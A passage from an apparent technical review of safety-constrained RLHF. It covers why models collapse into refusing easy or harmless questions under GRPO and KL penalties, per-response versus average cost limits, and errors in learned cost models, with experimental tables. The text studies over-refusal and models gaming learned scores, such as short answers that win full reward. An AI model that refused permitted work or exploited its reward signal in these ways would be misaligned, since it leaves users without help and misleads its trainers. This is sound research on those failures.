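- from the score: p(1 − p) · (expected score of answering)
- from the KL term: −β · p(1 − p) · (v − v₀).

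The gradients of the score and the KL term both contain the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering, so they shrink together as the model stops answering. Suppose the reference model answers 88 per cent of questions, the trained model answers 0.1 per cent, and β is 0.01. The KL gradient towards answering is then 0.09 × 0.001, while the average score gradient towards abstaining is 2.36 × 0.001. The total KL penalty for never answering is also limited, here to β · ln(1/0.12), or about 0.02 points.

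The best policy under a KL term would answer practically all easy questions, because the formula for it multiplies the reference model's odds of answering one by e^(0.73/0.01). The refusals therefore don't come from the exact optimum. Standard RLHF doesn't use a reversed KL term, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the trained model's. That version would keep pushing the model towards answering, because its penalty grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero.

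A developer could easily miss the collapse. As the model stops answering, its average score rises from −2.36 towards 0, which looks like progress on a training chart.

GRPO also distorts the penalty. If a group of eight contains one wrong answer and seven abstentions, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty k is 1 or 100. When answers are rare, training therefore behaves as if k were 1, and the threshold for answering falls from 0.82 to 0.5. The same arithmetic applies to a penalty on harm. At a weight of 0.9, the careful answer in the three-policy example scores −0.2, only slightly below refusal. But if the other responses in its group are all refusals, GRPO discourages it as strongly as if it had scored −20.

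Some developers discard groups with identical scores and sample again. Che and colleagues prove that this does not change the expected effect of the scores per sampled response. When the model answers 0.1 per cent of the time, developers need to sample about 125 times as many responses to fill each training step.

### The abstention runs

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions with RLOO. The first token had to be one of two symbols, for answering or refusing, so they could read the exact probability of answering. They tracked 500 easy questions kept out of training. In all three runs, the median probability of answering these fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps, and to 0.00002 or less by step 8,000. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time.

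Control runs used the same random choices as the original runs but removed the score signal from the hard questions, leaving their KL signal in place. In these runs, the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000. On a fixed set of prompts at the end of training, the score gradient had a length of 108 in the control and 0 in the collapsed models, where the KL gradient had a length below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is strong evidence that the score signal from the hard questions made the models stop answering the easy ones, and that both gradients then vanished.

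A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. Its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps, during which the model made almost no errors but was almost useless. The median then rose to 1.0, although the average reached only 0.65. So the plateau can end, but many training runs would stop before it does.

The proposed repair takes abstention out of training. The model must answer every question and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its score is

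α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After training, the system withholds answers whose confidence is below the threshold. The expected slope with respect to c is 2(q − c), which vanishes only when the reported confidence is accurate. The weight α must exceed 1. With α = 0, a model that is right 30 per cent of the time and says so scores 0.79 on average, while one that is always wrong and says so scores 1, so training would reward it for getting worse.

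With α = 2, the share of questions that cleared the confidence threshold rose from 47 per cent to between 78 and 81 per cent in the smaller model, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. Che and colleagues used a small added component to read confidence from the model's internal state, and did not test confidence that the model states in words.

### From unknown answers to harmful requests

The vanishing factor p(1 − p) does not depend on why a model refuses, so that part of the result should carry over to harmful requests. Training is more likely to drive p down when the penalty is heavy or harmless prompts are scarce. Suppose half the prompts are harmless, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 0 for answering, and half are dangerous, with a reward and cost of 10. Answering everything then has an average penalised score of 10 − 5w, so the collapse condition holds only when the weight w is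 above 2. If 80 per cent of the prompts are dangerous, it holds when w is above 1.25.

An adjustable multiplier falls when the model refuses everything, which makes answering worthwhile again, but it cannot supply the missing samples.

There are also reasons to expect less trouble in safety training. A model can probably tell a bomb-making request from a recipe more easily than it can tell which trivia answers it has remembered correctly, so training on dangerous prompts may have less effect on how it responds to harmless ones. Che and colleagues also made the model choose between two symbols at the first token, and did not test free-text refusals, which can shade into partial help. They built their training mixtures to satisfy the collapse condition.

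Their fix does not transfer well to dangerous requests. Requiring an answer to every such request during training would teach the model to write harmful material, and no simple check can tell whether a reply is "correct". Yuan and colleagues use a method that suits the problem better. They first use imitation to teach the intended kinds of reply, so the model can already write a careful answer when reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe output according to its severity and rewards helpfulness in output that follows the rules, so a careful answer can score higher than a refusal.

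### Competing rewards against over-refusal

The signal can also disappear from only one part of the score. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, encountered this while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers. They suspected that such models often decide to refuse before writing reasoning to match. To make the reasoning more exploratory, they rewarded it on harmful prompts for considering harmful possibilities, while rewarding the final answer for being safe. They also made half of the training prompts harmless and rewarded helpfulness on those, to prevent the model from collapsing into strict refusal.

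In the first version, GRPO added the two rewards and applied the total to the whole response. Answer safety soon levelled off near its maximum. When all eight answers in a group have the same safety score, that score drops out of the advantages, and only differences in the reasoning affect training. The reasoning became more and more harmful, including on harmless prompts, and the answers to harmless prompts became less helpful.

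Dropping responses whose answers were already fully safe did not work either. Harmful reasoning and unsafe answers tended to occur together, so training for safe answers alone made the reasoning less exploratory. The version that worked calculated separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer. Kim and Kumar scored models on a combined measure of resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless prompts, where 1 is perfect. The final model scored 0.930, compared with 0.910 for the model trained on the summed reward and 0.892 for one rewarded only for safe answers on harmful prompts. Because quality varied between checkpoints, the researchers averaged the parameters of four runs for each method. Even the weakest of these models was still useful, so the results are evidence of a moderate loss that better-targeted rewards can reduce.

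### Safety judges as rewards

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured how often GRPO groups provide no training signal in actual safety training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 300 steps, with eight responses per prompt. On harmful prompts, the reward was 1 minus the probability of harm according to Jev, a commercial safety judge. On borderline and general prompts, it was 1 minus the probability that the response was a refusal.

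On Llama, 70 to 75 per cent of the groups for harmful prompts had eight identical rewards. When the researchers rounded the judge's verdict to 0 or 1, the share rose to 92 per cent. Identical rewards aren't necessarily a fault, because all eight responses may be safe. But a refusal and a careful answer then earn the same reward, so the group doesn't train the model to prefer the careful answer.

The results below cover two runs of each final model. HarmBench measures how often harmful requests succeed, and OR-Bench-Hard measures how often models refuse harmless prompts that look dangerous. The win rate compares each model's answers to ordinary instructions with the starting model's answers.

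| Model and reward | HarmBench success | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | Win rate | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% | 444 |
| Llama, Jev reward | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% | 183, 283 |
| Llama, with helpfulness added | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% | 316, 307 |
| Qwen, before training | 24.0% | 17.9% | 50% | 432 |
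| Qwen, Jev reward | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% | 171, 221 |
| Qwen, with helpfulness added | 2.7%, 11.7% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% | 301, 297 |

With the plain Jev reward, the models became safer but less helpful. On Qwen, this was partly because the model refused much more often. On Llama, refusals of borderline prompts became rarer while the quality of ordinary answers fell, so refusing can't be the main explanation there. A short answer gets the full reward as long as it is not a refusal, and answers to ordinary instructions became 36 to 60 per cent shorter across the two models. Adding a helpfulness score for harmless prompts recovered most of the lost helpfulness, and on Llama it produced models that beat the starting model on both HarmBench and win rate, which suggests that the original reward left out something important.

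Two Llama runs came much closer to "neither safe nor useful" partway through. In one, GPT-4o mini judged every response to a harmful prompt with a yes or no. At step 100, 73 per cent of HarmBench requests succeeded and the win rate was 28.4 per cent. In the other run, GPT-4o mini judged only the cases where Jev was unsure, and the figures at step 100 were 51 and 22.2 per cent. At that point, both models were less safe and less helpful than the starting model. By step 200, HarmBench success was below 3 per cent in both runs, but their win rates were still below 36 per cent.

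Lee and colleagues leave the cause open. Missing signals don't seem enough to explain these collapses. The runs with rounded Jev verdicts had the most empty groups, but their share of safe responses to harmful prompts never fell below about 71 per cent in any 25-step window after the first, compared with lows of 43 and 53 per cent in the two collapsed runs. GPT-4o mini's mistakes may have contributed, and so may chance.

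One Qwen run that used both judges also made the model much less helpful, with almost no gain in safety on HarmBench. Its final win rate was only 20 per cent, and its HarmBench success rate was 23.7 per cent, almost the same as before training. But the reward for harmless prompts measured helpfulness only by whether the model refused, so this result doesn't show that GRPO failed to maximise its reward.

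## When the safety limit is an average or a learned score

Training can meet its cost limit and still produce a model that people judge both unsafe and overcautious. Averaging is one cause. Suppose that a model's responses to 90 prompts each have a cost of −1, and its responses to 10 others each have a cost of 8. The average is

(90 × (−1) + 10 × 8) / 100 = −0.1,

which meets a limit of 0 even though one response in ten is harmful. Some of the 90 low-cost responses may be needless refusals of harmless questions, since these lower the average too. The multiplier λ then falls, and training puts less weight on harm.

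### Safety compensation

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this effect safety compensation. Excessive caution on one prompt can offset harm on another. In their example, the responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though the second response is unsafe. If the model made its first response even more cautious, at a cost of −20, the limit would allow a cost of up to 20 on the second.

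To test this, Peng and colleagues chose training prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with Safe RLHF made the model no safer. In further runs, which they repeated five times, about a third of the 128 responses in a batch were still unsafe near the end of training with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few with their own method.

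### Penalising each response

Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), penalises each response for its own cost above the limit and then averages the penalties. The order of these steps affects the result. In the three-policy example, with a limit of 3 and a penalty weight of w, the penalties are as follows.

| Policy | Average reward | Penalty on the average cost | Average of the penalties on each response |
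|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always comply | 10 | 7w | 7w |
| Careful answer | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse 70%, comply 30% | 3 | 0 | 2.1w |

The 70/30 mixture therefore incurs no penalty under the method Pandit and colleagues use, but under RePO's penalty the careful answer scores highest at any weight above 1.07. RePO's penalty also removes the dent in the front, because refusals and careful answers both have zero penalty and careful answers earn more reward.

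The KL term also no longer works against the careful answer. With an even reference model, β = 1 and w = 2, the best policy answers carefully 92 per cent of the time, refuses 8 per cent and complies 0.1 per cent. Under a limit of 3 on the average cost, no value of β gave the careful answer more than about 35 per cent.

Peng and colleagues want no response to exceed the limit at all. With a KL term, no finite weight achieves this exactly, since every response that the reference model can give keeps some small probability. Slater's condition also fails, because an average of penalties cannot be below zero and so no policy can meet a limit of zero with room to spare. They therefore treat λ as a penalty weight that only rises, up to a fixed maximum:

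λ ← min(λ_max, λ + α · average excess cost).

The algorithm they run only approximates this objective. It updates safe responses according to reward alone, and unsafe ones according to both reward and cost. Both updates use advantages, measured against the predictions of a separate network, the critic. Suppose a model gives an equally harmful response to some prompt almost every time. An accurate critic predicts that cost, so the response's cost advantage is close to zero. If the model refuses once, the update depends only on the refusal's low reward and makes refusing less likely. The algorithm could therefore leave the harmful behavior in place, although optimizing the exact objective would not.

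### What the RePO experiments found

Peng and colleagues tested the final models in two ways. The cost model from the Safe RLHF project, which also supplied the training signal, scored responses to that project's test prompts. GPT-4o judged responses to a different set of prompts, most of them from other sources.

| Model | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
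|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

A model can meet a limit on average cost and still give many responses that are judged unsafe. The Safe RLHF model based on Llama had an average cost almost 7 points below the limit of 0, yet the cost model judged 23 per cent of its responses unsafe.

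Averaging can't fully explain the difference, however. The RePO models also had lower average costs and higher rewards, so these Safe RLHF runs probably failed to find the best policy for their own limit, like the run that Li and colleagues compared with GAPO.

The comparison varied more than the per-response penalty, although Peng and colleagues present it as a test of the penalty alone. For Alpaca, they used a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had already published. For Llama, they trained both the Safe RLHF and RePO models, but they used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for RePO and scaled the reward differently. The runs that began below the limit are better evidence of compensation.

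Pandit and colleagues penalise only the average cost in training, but they penalise each response's cost when the finished model answers. The model writes ten responses, and the system picks the one with the highest reward after subtracting the penalty. If at least one of the ten is within the limit, a large enough penalty weight ensures that the chosen response is at most slightly above it, as measured by the cost model. On 80 prompts, an expert judged 73 of the chosen responses both safe and helpful, compared with 44 when the same procedure used Safe RLHF's models. This compares whole systems, so the penalty may explain only part of the difference.

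### Confidence about the average

An average is also uncertain because developers estimate it from a sample. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF. During training, the method adds a margin to the measured average cost, proportional to the standard deviation of the costs. It then tests the finished model on held-out prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

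The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the algorithm doesn't return a model whose true average cost is above the limit. It assumes that the sample average is normally distributed and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. It does not limit the cost of any single response. In the example with 90 prompts at −1 and 10 at 8, the standard deviation is 2.7. With 1,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, the upper bound is about

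−0.1 + 1.28 × 2.7/√1000 ≈ 0.01,

so the model narrowly fails. With 4,000 test prompts the bound is about −0.05, and the model passes. More data make the developer surer of the average, but one response in ten is still harmful.

In 30 trials with a small model and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 trials would be about 4 per cent, so the result supports the guarantee. In single runs at five limits from 0 down to −12, HC-RLHF met every limit, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. But the cost model was trained on comparisons alone, without the term that Dai and colleagues use to fix the zero of the scale, so it is unclear how harmful a response with a cost of 0 is.

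### Limits on the worst responses

A limit can also apply to a model's most harmful outputs. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of outcomes. In the example with 100 prompts, the worst 10 per cent have an average cost of 8, so the model would fail a limit of 0. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version for RLHF that maximises the average reward of the worst fraction of responses to each prompt.

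In the three-policy example, always answering carefully is the best policy under a limit of 3 on the worst 10 per cent of responses. A mixture of refusing and complying could comply only 3 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 0.3. The careful answer remains best as long as the limit covers less than about 83 per cent of responses. Above that, the measure is so close to a plain average that a mixture is best again.

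In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the new model's whole distribution of costs with a reference model's. Their method, RAD, aims for first-order stochastic dominance, which means the new model's cost is no more likely than the reference model's to exceed any given threshold. Adding a constant to every cost would shift both distributions equally, so the comparison doesn't need a fixed zero.

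Dominance protects users only as well as the reference model does. Suppose the reference model refuses half the time and complies otherwise. The 70/30 mixture passes because it gives harmful answers less often, but a model that always answers carefully fails because all its responses have a cost above 1, compared with only half of the reference model's.

The training objective is looser than dominance. RAD in effect ranks each model's responses from least to most harmful and compares the two models at each position. It adds up the reductions in harm and requires the total to reach a target, but it doesn't subtract the increases. If the reference model always answers carefully, switching to the 70/30 mixture counts as an improvement of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, even though 30 per cent of responses become far more harmful. Chittepu, Joshi and their colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires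 the increases to vanish, and they report that this typically happens as training converges. Under a CVaR version, which would count only the most harmful 30 per cent of positions, the switch in this example would not count as an improvement.

The RAD experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven versions of the method, which differ in how much weight they give to the most harmful responses. The cost model classified 97 per cent of the CVaR version's responses as safe, compared with 93 per cent for Safe RLHF. The CVaR version had a higher average cost but a lower cost among its worst responses, which it is designed to reduce. Two versions, including the one with equal weights, produced a smaller share of safe responses than Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, GPT-4o mini chose the CVaR version over Safe RLHF in 29 per cent of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 25 per cent, a difference well within the variation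 between runs.

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) sets a stricter standard by requiring that a response stay within its safety budget with probability one. Its method tracks the remaining budget during generation and does not retrain the model.

Despite these alternatives, the average limit remains in use. Chittepu and colleagues kept the limit on expected cost, which they describe as a soft constraint, when they later developed their method for choosing among finished responses.

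### What stricter limits cost

A strict limit can rule out the answers a developer wants. If the per-response limit in the three-policy example is 2.9 instead of 3, only refusals satisfy it. With a moderate penalty, the careful answer can still score highest. Its score is 2.5 − 0.1w, which beats both alternatives at any weight w between 1.07 and 25. But RePO keeps raising the weight as long as any response exceeds the limit. With a step size of 0.1, the weight would rise from 1.07 to 25 in about 2,400 rounds, after which refusing would score highest. The maximum weight of 15 that Peng and colleagues set for Alpaca would prevent this in the example.

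Experiments show a similar loss of helpfulness. When Pandit and colleagues fixed their penalty weight at 30, all responses fell within the safe range, but many had low helpfulness scores. When the weight varied between 3 and 10, roughly half of the responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around safety training, were still unsafe. Three versions of RAD, including the CVaR version, did worse than Safe RLHF on helpfulness. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) calls the general problem a "safety tax", in which training against harmful behaviour also leads models to refuse harmless requests.

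Tail limits also need more computation. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that a simple method of training on the worst 10 per cent of sampled responses discards the other 90 per cent.

### How cost-model errors mislead training

All these limits apply to learned scores, and a stricter limit cannot correct a wrong score. Suppose a model can answer or refuse each of two prompts, one harmless and one dangerous. Refusing has a reward and cost of 0, and answering has a reward of 10. The true cost of answering is 0 for the harmless prompt and 10 for the dangerous one, but the cost model scores the harmless answer 5 and the dangerous answer 2.

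With a per-response limit of 3, answering the harmless prompt scores 10 − 2w, so refusing it is better at any weight above 5. Answering the dangerous prompt scores 10 at every weight, because the cost model scores that answer as within the limit. At weights above 5, exact training produces a model that refuses the harmless prompt and answers the dangerous one. This model is neither safe nor useful, but it meets its limit and has the highest possible training score. Lowering the weight below 5 makes the model answer the harmless prompt, but it still answers the dangerous one.

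Under an average limit, all prompts share one multiplier, λ, so the cost model's errors on some prompts affect the others. False alarms raise the measured average and push λ up for every prompt, while missed harm pushes it down. Training can also make missed harm more common, since a harmful response that isn't penalized keeps its full reward. A cost model may therefore be less accurate on responses from the model being trained than on a fixed test set.

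### Measured errors

Pandit and colleagues found that, among 1,000 labelled responses from Safe RLHF's test data, that project's cost model wrongly flagged 422 of the 466 safe responses as unsafe and missed none of the 534 unsafe ones. Their own cost model, which they trained on Safe RLHF's data for this test, wrongly flagged 22 safe responses and missed 8 unsafe ones.

The older model's result amounts to 58 per cent accuracy, which may not be typical. Peng and colleagues trained a smaller cost model on that project's data, also using comparisons and safety labels, and it matched 86 per cent of the safety labels.

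Pandit and colleagues attribute the older cost model's false alarms to sensitivity to keywords. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and is told that this is impossible without a lockpick and advised to call a locksmith. The older cost model scored this response as unsafe. It also flagged a response that refused to help someone obtain government data and called the proposed method "dangerous and unethical". Penalising such a reply could teach a model to refuse without explaining why. But these examples don't show that keywords cause the errors, because a cost model that flags nine in ten safe responses will flag many that contain alarming words whatever the cause. A better test would reword responses without changing their meaning.

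They also suggest that comparisons between responses cause false alarms. If annotators compare two safe responses, the cost model has to give one a higher cost, and enough comparisons can push that cost above zero. In their worked example, this happens once there are about twice as many comparisons as safety labels. However, the example fixes the safer response's score at −0.9. If training could also lower that score, it could satisfy the comparisons and keep both responses below zero. The Safe RLHF data also contain two safety labels for each comparison, the reverse of the ratio in the example.

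Labels also depend on the annotators' rules. Pandit and colleagues count any information with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. In one example, someone asked how citizens in a dystopian story could smuggle information past surveillance, and the response suggested encryption and secret codes. Both the researchers and their cost model classified the response as unsafe. A developer who wants a model to help novelists would consider that a false positive.

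Their cost model also misses some harm. It classified 898 of 1,000 responses from their final model as safe, but a human expert considered 56 of those unsafe.

Pandit and colleagues also trained a policy with each of the four combinations of cost model and penalty to separate their effects. People then judged the policies' responses to 200 jailbreak prompts from the JailbreakBench test set.

| Cost model | Training method | Safe | Safe and helpful |
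|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty above the limit | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New | Adjustable multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | Fixed penalty above the limit | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Replacing only the cost model raised the share of safe responses by 14 percentage points and the share that were both safe and helpful by 17.5 points. WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, ranked the four policies in the same order. This is fairly direct evidence that a better cost model can improve safety and helpfulness together, but chance may account for some of the difference because there was only one policy per combination.

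Why safety improved is less clear. The older cost model missed none of the unsafe responses in the earlier test, so missed harm can explain its weaker results only if training led to kinds of harmful response that the test didn't contain. False alarms could also make a model less safe if they narrow the difference in cost between safe and unsafe responses.

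## Results of Safe RLHF and its successors on language models

In the original Safe RLHF experiment, training made the language model both more helpful and much less harmful, so it is not an example of the multiplier leaving a model stuck at a bad policy. Later studies that used the method as a baseline got worse results, but their accounts of what went wrong conflict.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

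Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. They chose it partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers, sometimes to the same prompt. In each of three rounds, they collected responses from the latest model, had people annotate them, fitted new reward and cost models, and ran the constrained training. They named the resulting models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also tried to trick the model into giving harmful answers and added the successful attacks to the prompts.

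Annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they had to give a single overall preference. Ordinary RLHF on the overall preferences made the model notably more helpful but improved its harmlessness far less than Safe RLHF did.

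Annotators judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of Beaver-v3's. Dai and colleagues also had people and GPT-4 compare the models' answers in pairs, and converted the results into Elo ratings. Beaver-v3 was rated higher than Alpaca-7B for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Judge | Gain in helpfulness | Gain in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
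| People | 364 | 238 |
| GPT-4 | 245 | 268 |

On the usual Elo scale, a 238-point lead means the judge should prefer the newer model about 80 per cent of the time, and a 364-point lead means about 89 per cent.

The second round mainly reduced harmful content, and the third mainly raised helpfulness. But the settings also changed between rounds. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. The weight on a separate loss term, which trains the model to imitate Alpaca's original training answers, fell from 8 to 2 to 1. So the progress from Beaver-v1 to Beaver-v3 reflects new data, harder prompts and new settings as well as more training.

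One of the attacks on Beaver-v1 produced an answer that was not close to being safe or useful. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, the model declined to answer, discussed which weapons would suit, and then declined again. Dai and colleagues call this "partial harmfulness" and regard it as an intermediate state in a model that is improving on both goals. Beaver-v3 refused the same question without discussing suitable weapons.

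### How accurate the learned scores were

Dai and colleagues tested each round's scoring models on held-out annotations. The first two columns of results show how often a model ranked two responses as the annotators did, and the last column shows how often the sign of the cost matched the safety label.

| Round | Reward ranking | Cost ranking | Safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.13% | 74.47% | 95.62% |
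| 2 | 75.73% | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| 3 | 77.32% | 74.17% | 85.88% |

The ranking figures are good, given how often the annotators disagreed. The third safety figure is less impressive than it looks, because the share of safe responses rose from about 49 per cent in the first round to 89 per cent in the third, counting each response once for every pair it appears in. If the test data had the same mix, labelling every response safe would have been more accurate than the third cost model.

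The first figure also conflicts with the test by Pandit and colleagues, in which a Safe RLHF cost model got only 58 per cent of safety labels right. Such a wide gap probably reflects a difference in model version, test set or input format. The discrepancy matters because most later studies use scoring models from the same project both to train their policies and to judge them.

### Seven fixed weights

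For comparison, Dai and colleagues trained models to maximise R − w · C with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They measured how often each model's answers beat Alpaca-7B's on helpfulness and on harmlessness. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one of these at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced models, but these improved less than the model trained with the adaptive multiplier.

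This is good evidence that the adaptive method worked better in practice, but it does not show that every fixed weight selects the wrong policy. If a policy exactly maximises the objective at a weight of 1, no other policy can beat it on both helpfulness and harmlessness as scored in training. So if the Safe RLHF model was better on both, either the fixed-weight runs did not reach their optimum or the win rates measured something different from the training scores.

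The two methods also differ in more than the multiplier. With R and C as the raw scores, the published objectives are

- Safe RLHF: (R − λ · C)/(1 + λ) − β · KL
- fixed weight: R − w · C − β · KL.

Relative to the KL term, the learned scores count three times as heavily under the fixed penalty as in Safe RLHF at a weight of 2, and 101 times as heavily at a weight of 100. Unless the code corrected for this, the models with high fixed weights were much freer to drift from the reference model and exploit errors in the scores. A fairer test would run Safe RLHF's own code with λ held fixed at several values, including some between 2 and 5, where the published sweep tested no values.

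### What the multiplier curve shows

Dai and colleagues plot about 300 training steps from the first round. Once the model met the cost limit, the multiplier λ fell and training put less weight on safety. In a run stuck above its limit, the cost would stay too high and λ would keep growing. The Elo gains in helpfulness rule out a safe but useless model, which the λ curve cannot do because λ responds only to cost.

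λ recovers slowly once it has become small, which a single successful run would not reveal. In the first round, λ started at 1 with a step size of 0.01. With an average cost 2 points above the limit, λ would double in about 25 steps. With a cost 4 points below the limit, it would fall from 1 to 0.1 in about 225 steps. If the cost then rose to 2 points above the limit, λ would need about 450 steps to return to 1, which is longer than the whole run. The later rounds used a step size four times as large, which would shorten the recovery to a little over 100 steps.

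Dai and colleagues also chose which checkpoint of each run to report. They compared checkpoints using learned scores and a small human evaluation, looking for one where the model had trained enough but had not yet begun to exploit the scoring models. They did the same for the fixed-weight runs, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But a run that improved and later deteriorated would still appear as a success, so the published scores show that training reached a good policy at some point, but not that it would have stayed there.

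### Constrained DPO

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) keeps the multiplier but replaces reinforcement learning with DPO. For the current λ, the method marks the response with the higher r − λ · c as preferred in each of 15,000 pairs and trains the model on those preferences. It then estimates the new model's average cost from four responses to each of 1,000 prompts and adjusts λ. At the end, it returns the model with the highest reward that met the cost limit.

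The experiments started from a Llama-2-7B model trained on BeaverTails, a dataset of paired responses with separate helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. The Safe RLHF model was the published Beaver-v1. Each model was scored on five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts, with a cost limit of 0.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, before DPO | 1.78 | 10.63 |
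| DPO on helpfulness only | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

Beaver-v1's cost was almost 12 points below the limit, and its reward was the lowest. Beaver-v1 was trained from the older Alpaca-7B, which Liu and colleagues did not test, so the table does not show whether Safe RLHF made the model less helpful. But Peng and colleagues did compare a published Safe RLHF model with Alpaca-7B, and found that the Safe RLHF model had a lower reward and a cost far below the limit.

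So much slack suggests that Beaver-v1 does not solve its constrained problem, at least on these prompts. An exact solution stays below the limit only if the model with the highest reward would have met the limit anyway. That is very unlikely here, because the helpfulness-only model has a cost of 12.45. The heavy imitation term in the first round may have held the reward down, and Dai and colleagues selected checkpoints for quality rather than for closeness to the limit.

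Liu and colleagues call the model with λ = 0.4 the optimal policy for this limit, because it has the highest reward of the models that meet it. It does poorly on its own training objective, however. At a weight of 0.4, its penalised score is

4.26 + 0.4 × 0.58 = 4.49,

while the model trained with λ = 1 scores 6.69 and even Beaver-v1 scores 5.05. With their KL coefficient of 0.1, the KL term could justify choosing the 0.4 model over the λ = 1 model only if its divergence from the reference model were smaller by about 22. More likely, training on a fixed set of pairs did not find the best policy for that weight.

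A developer could do as well with a crude mixture, using the helpfulness-only model for 43 per cent of requests and the λ = 1 model for the rest. The average cost would be just below 0 and the average reward about 4.3. The model with λ = 0.4 may behave much like such a mixture. Liu and colleagues report a spread of 16.70 around its average cost. If that is a standard deviation and the costs follow a bell curve, about 49 per cent of its responses have a cost above 0, compared with about 22 per cent for the λ = 1 model and 13 per cent for Beaver-v1. A developer who cares about individual harmful answers might well prefer Beaver-v1, despite its lower reward.

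### Learning from cost comparisons directly

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, also remove the separate reward and cost models. They object to Safe RLHF mainly because it requires three trained models (reward, cost and policy), which takes a lot of memory. They first train a model with ordinary DPO on helpfulness comparisons, then use its probabilities in place of the reward when they train the final model on harmlessness comparisons.

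The step relies on the formula for the best policy at a given λ. Rearranged, it gives the difference in cost between two responses as

c₁ − c₂ = (1/λ) · [(r₁ − r₂) − β · (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)],

where ℓ is the logarithm of the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. Training adjusts the policy until the right-hand side predicts which response annotators considered more harmful. The factor 1/λ means that the method needs a positive multiplier, and small errors in the reward differences matter more as λ shrinks.

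Du and colleagues prove bounds on how far their method's result can fall short of the best reward and how far it can exceed the limit. In experiments on the Safe RLHF data and on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, they report a state-of-the-art trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. They also report that their method does better than SACPO, a stepwise form of DPO, and about as well as its variant P-SACPO. They object to Safe RLHF because it requires a lot of computation, which would be true even if it always found the best policy.

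### Meeting a safety target

Huang and colleagues tested one-shot dualization, which finds the multiplier before training the policy. They started from the same Alpaca-7B model as Dai and colleagues and used the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. They trained one model for each of eight multipliers between 0.10 and 2.0, then compared each model's gain in average safety score with the gain they had predicted from stored responses. For six of the eight, the prediction fell within the 95 per cent confidence interval of the measured gain. The other two models were slightly safer than predicted.

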